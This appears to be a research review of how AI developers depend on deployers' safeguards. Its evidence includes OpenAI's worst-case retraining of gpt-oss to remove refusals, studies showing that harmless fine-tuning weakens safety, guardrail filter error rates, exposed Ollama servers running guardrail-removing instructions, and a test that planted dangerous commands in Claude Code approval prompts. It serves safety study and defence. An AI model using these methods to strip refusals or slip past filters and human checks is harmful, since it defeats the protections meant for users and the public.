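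OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. Deployers have a reason to use them, because they let OpenAI penalise one user instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when the company has high confidence that someone has violated its policies, it can block that person's identifier. For customers whose data OpenAI retains, rules covering models such as GPT-6 Cyber allow it to temporarily suspend a deployer's entire organisation over suspicious cybersecurity activity if the deployer hasn't implemented identifiers. One person's activity could therefore interrupt service for all of the deployer's users. If the deployer has implemented identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

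A developer can rely on this more than on a recommendation in a model card, because the deployer suffers if it doesn't cooperate and OpenAI can see whether requests carry an identifier. OpenAI can't easily tell whether the identifiers are accurate, since the deployer creates them. A careless deployer might use one code for everybody or let a blocked user open a new account. Identifiers also help only after OpenAI has noticed the abuse.

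The table compares what Meta and OpenAI ask of deployers. Developers can change these terms at any time and may agree on different terms with large customers.

| Model | What the developer expects | Does the deployer promise it? | Can the developer check? | What happens if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, downloaded | Filters and other guardrails | No, though it promises to follow the use policy | No, unless someone tells Meta | Meta can end the licence if the deployer also broke its terms |
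| Muse Glimmer, downloaded | Guardrails and human approval of irreversible actions | No | No, unless someone tells Meta | The licence sets no penalty |
| gpt-oss, downloaded | Extra safeguards in some contexts | No, it promises to obey the law | No, unless someone tells OpenAI | OpenAI can't withdraw the model |
| OpenAI's hosted models | An identifier for each user | No, OpenAI recommends it | Partly, since OpenAI sees the identifiers but not the people | A suspension may affect every user |

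Deployers may do much more than they promise. Hospitals, for example, have their own reasons to want a safe tool. Later surveys and measurements give a better idea of what deployers do. But the developers' documents contain little evidence that Meta or OpenAI checks the safeguards it recommends for downloaded models.

### Judging a release with or without deployers' safeguards

A developer that expects deployers to add filters can test the model with those filters in place. This expected-case test estimates how the finished product will behave if deployers follow the developer's advice. A worst-case test instead assumes that nobody adds safeguards and that somebody tries to remove those already in the model.

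Meta uses expected-case tests for common applications. It tested chatbots and other systems that combined Llama models with Llama Guard, and it tested Muse Glimmer with filters. This is reasonable for a deployer choosing a product, because it shows what the recommended combination can do. Meta also tests the model itself for some dangerous abilities, so its assessment doesn't rely entirely on filters.

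An expected-case result can badly understate the risk from an open-weight model. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests by itself but only 2% with a filter. If half of all harmful requests go to copies without a filter, the model answers 11% of them overall. If the people running those copies have also trained away the model's refusals, the overall rate rises to about 51%. The 2% test result is accurate only for the copies with a filter.

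In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the worst-case test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. They criticise the usual practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because it measures only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain.

OpenAI judges hosted models differently. Around the time it released gpt-oss, it treated its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under its safety framework, this means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework lets OpenAI take into account safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from such a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability with no safeguards left. The difference makes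 sense because OpenAI runs the safeguards on its hosted models and can tighten them after release.

### What OpenAI's worst-case test found

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated the attack with the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

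They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to search the web and used another model to plant errors in laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

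On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the retraining, it scored above the human experts. A developer that reported only the first score would have given the impression that the model was unable to answer.

The retrained model was less impressive at practical laboratory work and still found fewer errors in protocols than the experts did. It scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, on every in-house biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. In cybersecurity, it scored within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level challenges, but none of the models OpenAI tested could complete a simulated attack on a network. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level, and its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below that level.

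The test also casts doubt on filtering training data, a safeguard that seems hard to remove. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. Yet once both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. A more thorough filter might work better, but developers shouldn't assume that cutting some of the data removes the ability.

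Outside reviewers, including the AI evaluation group METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and a new test that the model could not have seen. The method received more scrutiny than developers usually describe for the filters they recommend to deployers, although OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision.

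A worst-case test still depends on what the tester thinks an attacker can do. A government could spend more than a few million dollars, and OpenAI acknowledges that better techniques might draw out more of the model's capabilities. Such techniques will probably appear after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the weights. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model. A real attacker would have to keep evading OpenAI's monitoring to get that much help from o3, so gpt-oss could be more useful to them even if it is slightly less capable.

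### Comparing a model with those already available

OpenAI also assessed how much gpt-oss would add to the dangers from existing open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well. On four outside tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored an average of three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 when both could search the web. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the assessment and made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

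This comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI retrained only its own model for misuse and so probably underestimated how dangerous its competitors' models already were.

But if every developer makes the same comparison, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each release a model that scores four points above the best one available. Each can correctly call its own contribution small, but together they raise the score by 40 points. A developer that relies on this argument is counting on other companies' past releases, much as it might count on deployers' future filters, and it can't judge from either whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

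Meta made a similar comparison for Muse Glimmer, which scored 37% on a test of virology troubleshooting, against 48% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred the model's cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks from the ratings of Muse Spark, a more capable model, rather than from separate tests. That inference is sound if Muse Spark's ratings describe only what it can do, but it would be much weaker if they took into account safeguards on Meta's servers, which a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer lacks.

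### When each test is appropriate

Worst-case tests would be far too strict if developers applied them to every kind of harm. Almost any useful open-weight model would fail one for phishing, for example, because a phishing email looks like an ordinary email. The tests are also expensive, and few small developers could match OpenAI's training software. They make most sense for harms so severe that even one successful attacker matters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Partnership on AI also reports suggestions that developers hold open models to a higher standard than hosted ones, because developers have fewer ways to reduce an open model's risks after release.

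For the notes tool, an expected-case test is usually more informative than a worst-case one. Nobody is trying to make the tool omit an allergy, and testing it without a clinician or dose checker would reveal little about what happens in a hospital. But the developer needs evidence about how many clinics use those checks, and if many don't, it should also test the tool without them.

A worst-case test also changes which precautions a developer has reason to fund. Refusals that an attacker can train away don't count in such a test, so a developer preparing for it would do better to spend money on removing dangerous abilities or keeping the model hosted. A developer that judged its spending by the worst case alone might neglect refusals, which are still useful to honest deployers because their users mostly can't retrain the model.

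### Contracts that shift liability

Developers ask much more of deployers when it comes to paying for harm. Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta supplies the model "as is", with no promise that it works or suits any purpose, and the deployer accepts the risks of using it. Meta isn't liable for the deployer's lost profits or indirect losses. The deployer must also indemnify Meta by covering the cost of claims that others bring over the deployer's use or distribution of the model. The warranty and liability clauses still protect Meta after it ends the licence.

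Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the October 2023 terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed responsibility for quality and accuracy. Most capped their liability at $200 or less, or at what the customer had paid. Anthropic's indemnity was the broadest, requiring businesses to cover it against nearly any claim related to their access to its models, even if they had followed the rules. Companies revise these terms often.

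The institute found that developers gave their customers no enforceable assurances that models were safe or that they would provide good information about them, and it thought that small firms lacked the bargaining power to get such assurances. It was responding to the argument that regulators need only regulate deployers, because deployers would then insist on both. The EU has since required developers to supply documentation, which partly addresses the problem. But documenting a weakness doesn't compensate the firm if the weakness turns out to be worse than described.

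An indemnity changes who pays after an accident, whereas a safeguard makes the accident less likely or less harmful. If the notes tool causes $2m of harm a year, it will still cause $2m after the firm signs an indemnity, unless the firm also changes how it uses the tool. The firm might respond by hiring a pharmacist to check doses, and the harm might then fall to $500,000, but that reduction would come from the checks. The signature alone is therefore no reason for a developer to cut its own testing.

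Liability can still encourage a deployer to be careful, as long as the deployer has money to lose and some way of preventing the harm. A small firm may have neither. If it can't afford to honour its indemnity, Meta has to pay the rest of the claim. Even a large indemnity wouldn't help the firm find a backdoor that its ordinary tests can't detect.

This transfer of liability may also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. In Tsoy's model, it makes no difference which company is liable, because the companies adjust the fee between them to compensate. But a firm that downloads Llama 4 for free can't ask for a discount for taking on Meta's liability. The indemnity can therefore reduce the developer's expected costs without anyone paying for more safety.

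## Experiments on safeguards and on people who expect a second check

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who wanted to remove the model's refusals. But a deployer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, for example by retraining it on harmless clinical notes. Researchers have measured how much this kind of retraining weakens refusals, how well filters work, and whether people check less carefully when somebody else is also checking. Their results can supply some of the numbers a developer would need to decide how much to spend on safety, but none of the researchers observed a company making that decision.

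### Harmless retraining can weaken refusals

In an early experiment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model from OpenAI, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They retrained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after retraining, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

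Retraining on the Alpaca dataset raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The Dolly dataset caused smaller increases, to 23.9% and 12.1%. OpenAI retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own servers, but this did not prevent the increase. OpenAI also screened customers' training data for harmful content, but screening can't help when the data is harmless.

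Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 of them, about a fifth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers still got the worst rating. Qi and colleagues concluded that a company retraining a model for a school tutoring app should invest as much in safety as the model's original developer did. A two-person start-up couldn't realistically do that, but it could repeat the developer's safety tests after retraining if the developer supplied them.

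The result has held up in newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada retrained two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. They again used Alpaca and Dolly, without any questions related to safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. They tested 150 retrained versions on 440 unsafe requests, and in every case retraining substantially increased the share that the model fulfilled.

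The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed used in retraining. In the most extreme case, Meta's model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, with nothing else changed. A deployer that tests one retrained version therefore can't assume that the next will behave the same way, even if the training data is the same.

Fraser and colleagues also retrained Meta's model on answers it had written itself. This did much less damage than training on answers written by people, which suggests that the new material causes most of the loss. That is discouraging for the notes firm, which retrains its model to teach it something new. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning companies probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

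Better training methods may reduce the problem. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary retraining on school maths problems substantially weakened two models' refusals. A new method preserved them much better and still gave competitive maths results. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless retraining disrupts the mechanism that triggers refusals, and that this explains why safety is both easy to lose and possible to recover. If so, a deployer might be able to repair its model fairly cheaply, but only if it notices the damage.

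The deployer may not have done the retraining itself. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) considers organisations that download a model somebody else has already retrained, often without a full account of how it was retrained. They must then decide whether to deploy, repair or reject it.

### Conflicting results for medical models

The notes firm might choose a model already adapted for medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries, such as those about overdoses, drug interactions and poisoning. A safe answer would refuse, urge caution or direct the person to proper care. GPT-5 judged the answers, and human experts reviewed a sample. The table compares one of Meta's general models with three medical models from the same Llama 3.1 family.

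| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training, because different groups made these models with different data and methods. But it shows how much a deployer's choice of model can affect safety. A developer that knew only that its customers used "a medical version of Llama" would have very little idea how often that version gave unsafe answers.

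*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical. It reports that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts, while Aloe and two other medical families had become less safe. Medical training brought no significant safety benefit overall. The models in that test controlled a robot that attends to patients, which may explain the disagreement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about retraining can change with the choice of benchmark or judge.

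A lower refusal rate doesn't always make a product less safe, either. The 440 requests that Fraser and colleagues used include some for medical, legal and financial advice, which a specialised product might be right to answer. The notes firm would learn more from a test that resembles its own product than from a general score.

These experiments matter for a developer's safety budget because they change how much harm the developer can expect its model's refusals to prevent. Suppose a third of harmful requests go to versions that deployers have retrained, and the Alpaca results for GPT-3.5 Turbo apply to those versions. Refusals would then fail on 14.3% of harmful requests overall, compared with 5.5% in the developer's own tests. The developer would need surveys or usage data to find out the true share.

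The results also contradict the assumption in both game-theory models that a deployer can add to a model's safety but not reduce it. Because retraining will weaken refusals, a developer may get more protection by giving deployers a safer training method and a set of tests than by training the model to refuse more requests.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Some model-level safeguards last much longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, including many harmless ones, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

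The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Filtering didn't appear to reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models remained substantially resistant throughout, while safeguards added after a model's main training had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. Retraining on harmless material did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards added later.

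By contrast, removing some of the biology data from gpt-oss's training seemed to make little difference once the model had lost its refusals. Two likely reasons are that O'Brien and colleagues filtered more thoroughly and that OpenAI let its model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when somebody supplied it along with the question, so a search tool can make up for what the training data left out. Combining data filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection, but none of the defences they tested withstood a combination of attacks.

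The models were also small, and the questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. The experiment is good evidence that the effects of data filtering can survive a deployer's ordinary retraining, but much weaker evidence that filtering would stop a skilled attacker with an advanced model.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A larger model would need more filtering, and the developer would also have to pay for designing and testing the filter. If filtering remains this small a share of training costs, a developer would struggle to justify omitting it on the grounds that deployers might have their own filters.

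The main drawback may be that legitimate researchers lose information they need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a hosted model could give only trusted users access to a separate database of this information. The developer would remove the material for all users, and a deployer that knows its users could decide who gets it back. This uses the deployer's knowledge without depending on every deployer to be careful.

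### What filters catch and what they block by mistake

Deployers' filters vary widely in how much they catch. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found that some missed many harmful prompts while others blocked many harmless ones. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced filters, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones.

Filters do much worse when the harm lies in a long task for an AI agent. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the best filter tested, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27% of harmful tasks when given their full descriptions. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%, and a deployer that paid to run its largest version would have caught hardly any more than with a version that had less than a tenth as many parameters. The filters received only descriptions of the tasks, so monitoring what an agent does might catch more.

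A developer that counted on Llama Guard to stop 90% of harmful requests could therefore be badly wrong if deployers started using its model for agents. Even if every deployer had installed the same filter, it would stop a much smaller share of the harm.

Developers also can't rely as much on a filter that wrongly blocks requests, because a deployer may turn it off. The makers of two new filters report fewer false alarms than TRACE found for PolyGuard-8B. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the HERALD filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of ordinary prompts on average. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a rate of 4.8% for the Arbiter filter on a harder test of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

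| Filter | Harmless prompts in the test | Wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD | Ordinary tasks, including maths and programming | 1.1% to 1.4% | 110 to 140 |
| Arbiter | Prompts with alarming words | 4.8% | 480 |
| PolyGuard-8B | The harmless prompts in *TRACE* | 9.1% | 911 |

The table can't be used to rank the filters, because each was tested on different prompts. HERALD's average also covers a range of flag rates, from zero on maths and programming prompts to between 2.9% and 6.1% on the general instructions in Alpaca. Clinical notes often mention overdoses and suicide, so they are probably more like the prompts in Arbiter's test than those in HERALD's.

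False alarms can far outnumber correct ones when few requests are harmful. Suppose the notes tool receives 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and its filter performs as PolyGuard-8B did. It catches nine of the ten but also blocks about 910 legitimate requests, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If an employee needs two minutes to review each flag, the firm pays for about 30 hours of work to find nine harmful requests. The firm may decide this is worthwhile if the nine are serious enough, but a developer that expects somebody to read every flag should know how many there are.

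### What a filter adds to the model's own refusals

To measure how much protection a filter adds, researchers need to test the same requests on the model with and without the filter, because a catch rate alone doesn't show the difference. They should also hold the false alarm rate constant, since any safeguard can catch more harmful requests by blocking more requests overall.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read a model's internal activity with the model's own behaviour. At the same rate of false alarms, the monitors were no better at detecting harmful requests. This fits the earlier warning about correlated failure, but a filter separate from the model might still improve detection.

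Li and colleagues tested four filters in their medical study. The filters reduced some failures but blocked requests unreliably and gave little useful help in place of an unsafe answer. A refusal can itself be unsafe in medicine. Someone asking about an accidental overdose needs to be told to get emergency care, and a filter that replaces the whole answer with a standard refusal may remove that advice.

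Developers setting a safety budget can use these tests to get a rough upper limit on what a deployer's filter can contribute. A filter contributes that much only if the deployer has switched it on and users' requests resemble the test prompts. The tests don't measure whether developers spend less on refusals when good filters are available, which would be evidence of crowding out.

### People who check after a robot

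Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called social loafing, in which people make less effort in a team than they would alone. It is close to what Sagan called shirking.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others received pictures that a robot arm called Panda had apparently inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment, after which it missed five defects. (The researchers had prepared the marks in advance, and the robot inspected nothing.)

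Among the 42 people in the analysis, those working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.3. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they looked, how much of each picture they examined or how much effort they thought they had made. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working after the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention to them.

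A company that measured only how long its staff spent checking would have missed this. The notes firm could show the developer records of clinicians opening every summary and spending 20 seconds on it, but they might still be overlooking errors. Planting known errors, as suggested earlier for the developer's list of assumptions, would test their attention more directly.

But the benefit of the robot's check far outweighed the loss of attention. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If people left its correct marks in place, the robot and the person together found about 94, or 98%, compared with about 80% for a person working alone. The loss of attention roughly doubled the average number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7.

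### People who know that somebody will check after them

A developer is more like the first of two inspectors, since it knows a deployer will check later. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched pictures resembling breast X-rays for a rare target, the letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were making the first or second inspection in a pair. Their computers weren't connected to each other, so the experiments isolated the effect of this belief.

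In the first experiment, with 60 people, nobody saw their partner's results. Neither first nor second inspectors made less effort than people working alone. When Cymek combined the partners' results, pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Two people working alone would together have found about 65% if they had missed targets independently.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a highly reliable partner. They spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each picture. First inspectors, who knew their marks would be passed on, spent 8.9 seconds. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group. When the marks stopped in the final part, pairs still found almost twice as many targets as people working alone.

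Expecting a second check did not make first inspectors careless. This is mild evidence against the idea that people automatically relax when they know someone will check their work, but each group had only about 20 people, too few to detect a small effect.

Other studies that Cymek reviews found stronger effects under different conditions. In a simulated chemical plant where people had several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. In a proofreading experiment, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when checking after a reliable colleague, but not after an unreliable one. One study found that when two people monitored an automated system at the same time, both cut back so much that together they checked no more than one person would alone.

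If deployers react in the same way, they may check a developer with a good safety record less carefully than one with a poor record. A deployer that sees detailed results of the developer's safety tests might also check less than one that knows only that tests took place. But deployers need those details to find the model's weaknesses, so the developer could ask them to record their own findings before sharing the details with them.

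The first inspectors' diligence in these experiments is weak evidence about whether a developer would cut back on testing. The inspectors gained nothing financially by checking less, whereas a developer that tests less saves money. A company also makes such decisions deliberately, perhaps after advice from lawyers and engineers, while people can become inattentive without choosing to. The results for second inspectors apply more directly to deployers, whose staff are also individuals looking at work that already seems correct.

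### Double-checking in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have often required two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that two checks reduce errors or harm more than one does. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the other reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across the studies that measured how often nurses double-checked, the rate ranged from 52% to 97% of doses.

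*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The error rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but nurses had to double-check almost 1,200 medications to prevent one error. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered much in practice.

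Part of the explanation may be that the second check is rarely independent. The clearest evidence comes from a children's hospital in Australia, where observers followed 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 patients, according to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an article from the research centre behind the study. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most medicines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, give the results for 3,563 doses that needed one:

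| What the nurses did | Share of doses |
|---|---|
| Independent double check | 1.0% |
| Primed double check, in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 6.5% |

The researchers concluded that primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check, according to an extract on the website IVTeam. An administrator who counted any second check as compliance would have reported a rate of over 90%, although staff did almost none of the independent checks the hospital's policy required.

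In the 14 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses departed from the rules for practical reasons, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also checked less when they trusted their colleagues or knew the drug well. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems seemed to help, but the evidence was limited.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, replied to the 2019 review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that hospitals should keep using independent double checks, but judiciously. That seems reasonable, since a lack of good studies is not evidence that independent checks fail, and the Australian results mostly concern checks that weren't independent.

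A clinician who reads the notes tool's summary before the original note is making a primed check, because the summary influences what they look for. An allergy that the summary leaves out is easy to overlook in a long note. The check would be more independent if the firm asked clinicians to list the drugs, doses and allergies from the note before seeing the summary. But this would take much of the time the tool is supposed to save, so the firm might reserve it for high-risk drugs. A developer that has cut its medical testing because clinicians "double-check" the summaries should find out whether those checks are primed or independent.

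## Surveys and measurements of what deployers do

The Australian hospital study was informative because observers watched what nurses did rather than just reading the hospital's policy. Evidence about companies that deploy AI models is mostly less direct. Researchers have read the companies' documents, scanned the internet for models that outsiders can access, and interviewed engineers. One developer has published how often its users approve an AI agent's actions.

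### What makers of AI agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the makers of 30 prominent AI agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. The index has 45 fields for each agent, eight of which concern safety, including guardrails, safety tests and outside testing. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

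| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications that can use tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents that operate a browser or computer | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Platforms for automating business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Platforms where customers build their own agents, such as Zapier's and Salesforce's, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and gave little information about built-in ones. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off environment.

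These platforms add another company to the supply chain. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models with safeguards from Purple Llama, Meta's collection of safety tools. Because the models and safeguards come from different developers, they may be less likely to fail together. HubSpot also requires a person to approve an agent's actions by default, but its customers can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can work without approval. So even if OpenAI knew that HubSpot was careful, it might not know whether anyone checks a particular agent's work.

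Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model behind it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these agents and train their models. None of the firms that built agents on another company's model had published such a report, although those are the firms whose safeguards a developer would be relying on.

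Staufer and colleagues entered "none found" when they found no public information about a safeguard, and "none" only when they had confirmed that it was absent. They didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some of the others may have safeguards that they describe only to customers, so the index probably overstates how many agents lack them.

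The choice of agents may have the opposite effect. The index includes only agents that attracted a lot of public interest or came from a prominent or highly valued company. A two-person start-up would rarely qualify, and it probably has fewer safeguards than Salesforce. The index is therefore better evidence of what a developer can learn from public documents than of what the developer's deployers do.

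### What developers know about the use of their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they might disclose about their flagship models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed many of the criteria and scored a partly different set of companies.

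Five of the criteria concern protections against misuse after release, including whether the developer supplies or recommends safeguards for deployers. Another five concern usage data, such as how much people use the model, where and for what. Developers averaged 75% on the protections and 25% on usage data. The table shows some of the larger gaps, along with the two companies that scored highest on usage data.

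| Developer | Protections after release | Usage data |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 100% | 0% |
| Meta | 80% | 0% |
| Amazon | 100% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 60% |
| IBM | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 100% | 100% |

Developers publish much more about what deployers could do than about what happens after release. Some may have private usage data. Anthropic has published findings from a million conversations, but these were with consumers, so the findings provide little information about the safeguards that business customers add.

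The high scores for IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, don't show that either company knows what its customers do, even though Writer's score was perfect. The scoring rules give a developer credit for disclosing that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company it would need to get it from. Both IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what.

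None of the 100 criteria measures how many deployers have installed the safeguards that a developer recommends, so a developer could score 100 without knowing even roughly how many have.

### Open-weight models exposed to the internet

Outsiders can observe some self-hosted models directly. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports a search for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting lets it accept them from anyone.

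Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, for instance to run code or contact other software. At least 201 used standard instructions for the model to drop its safety guardrails.

Most of these computers were not online all the time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 21,100 on a single day around September 2025, roughly an eighth of the total from the longer search. The single-day count better indicates how many exposed models a stranger could use at any one time.

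The researchers found 201 computers with guardrails removed, only 0.1% of the total, but the true share could be higher. They could detect removal only from the instructions a computer revealed when they contacted it. Someone who had retrained a model to stop refusing wouldn't need instructions that remove guardrails, and a careful criminal would have little reason to leave his computer open to strangers.

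The search also can't show how careless self-hosting companies are in general, because it never finds companies that keep Ollama's default setting. If the firm that makes the clinical-notes tool ran its model safely inside a hospital's network, the researchers would not have seen the model.

An exposed server can let people bypass a deployer's safeguards. Suppose the notes firm builds a login page and a filter into its application but leaves the Ollama server behind it open. The filter covers doctors who use the application, and the firm could truthfully tell the developer that it has one, but a stranger who finds the server can send requests straight to the model.

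The developer would also struggle to warn the firm. Llama was the most common model family on the exposed computers, but Meta doesn't run those computers, and SentinelLABS reports that even security teams often can't identify who is responsible for a given machine.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Meta suggests that deployers have a person confirm an agent's irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how well that works. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before taking certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests.

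Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission, which suggests that they examine the plans more closely. The low rejection rate for permission requests doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that turns off permission requests.

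Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

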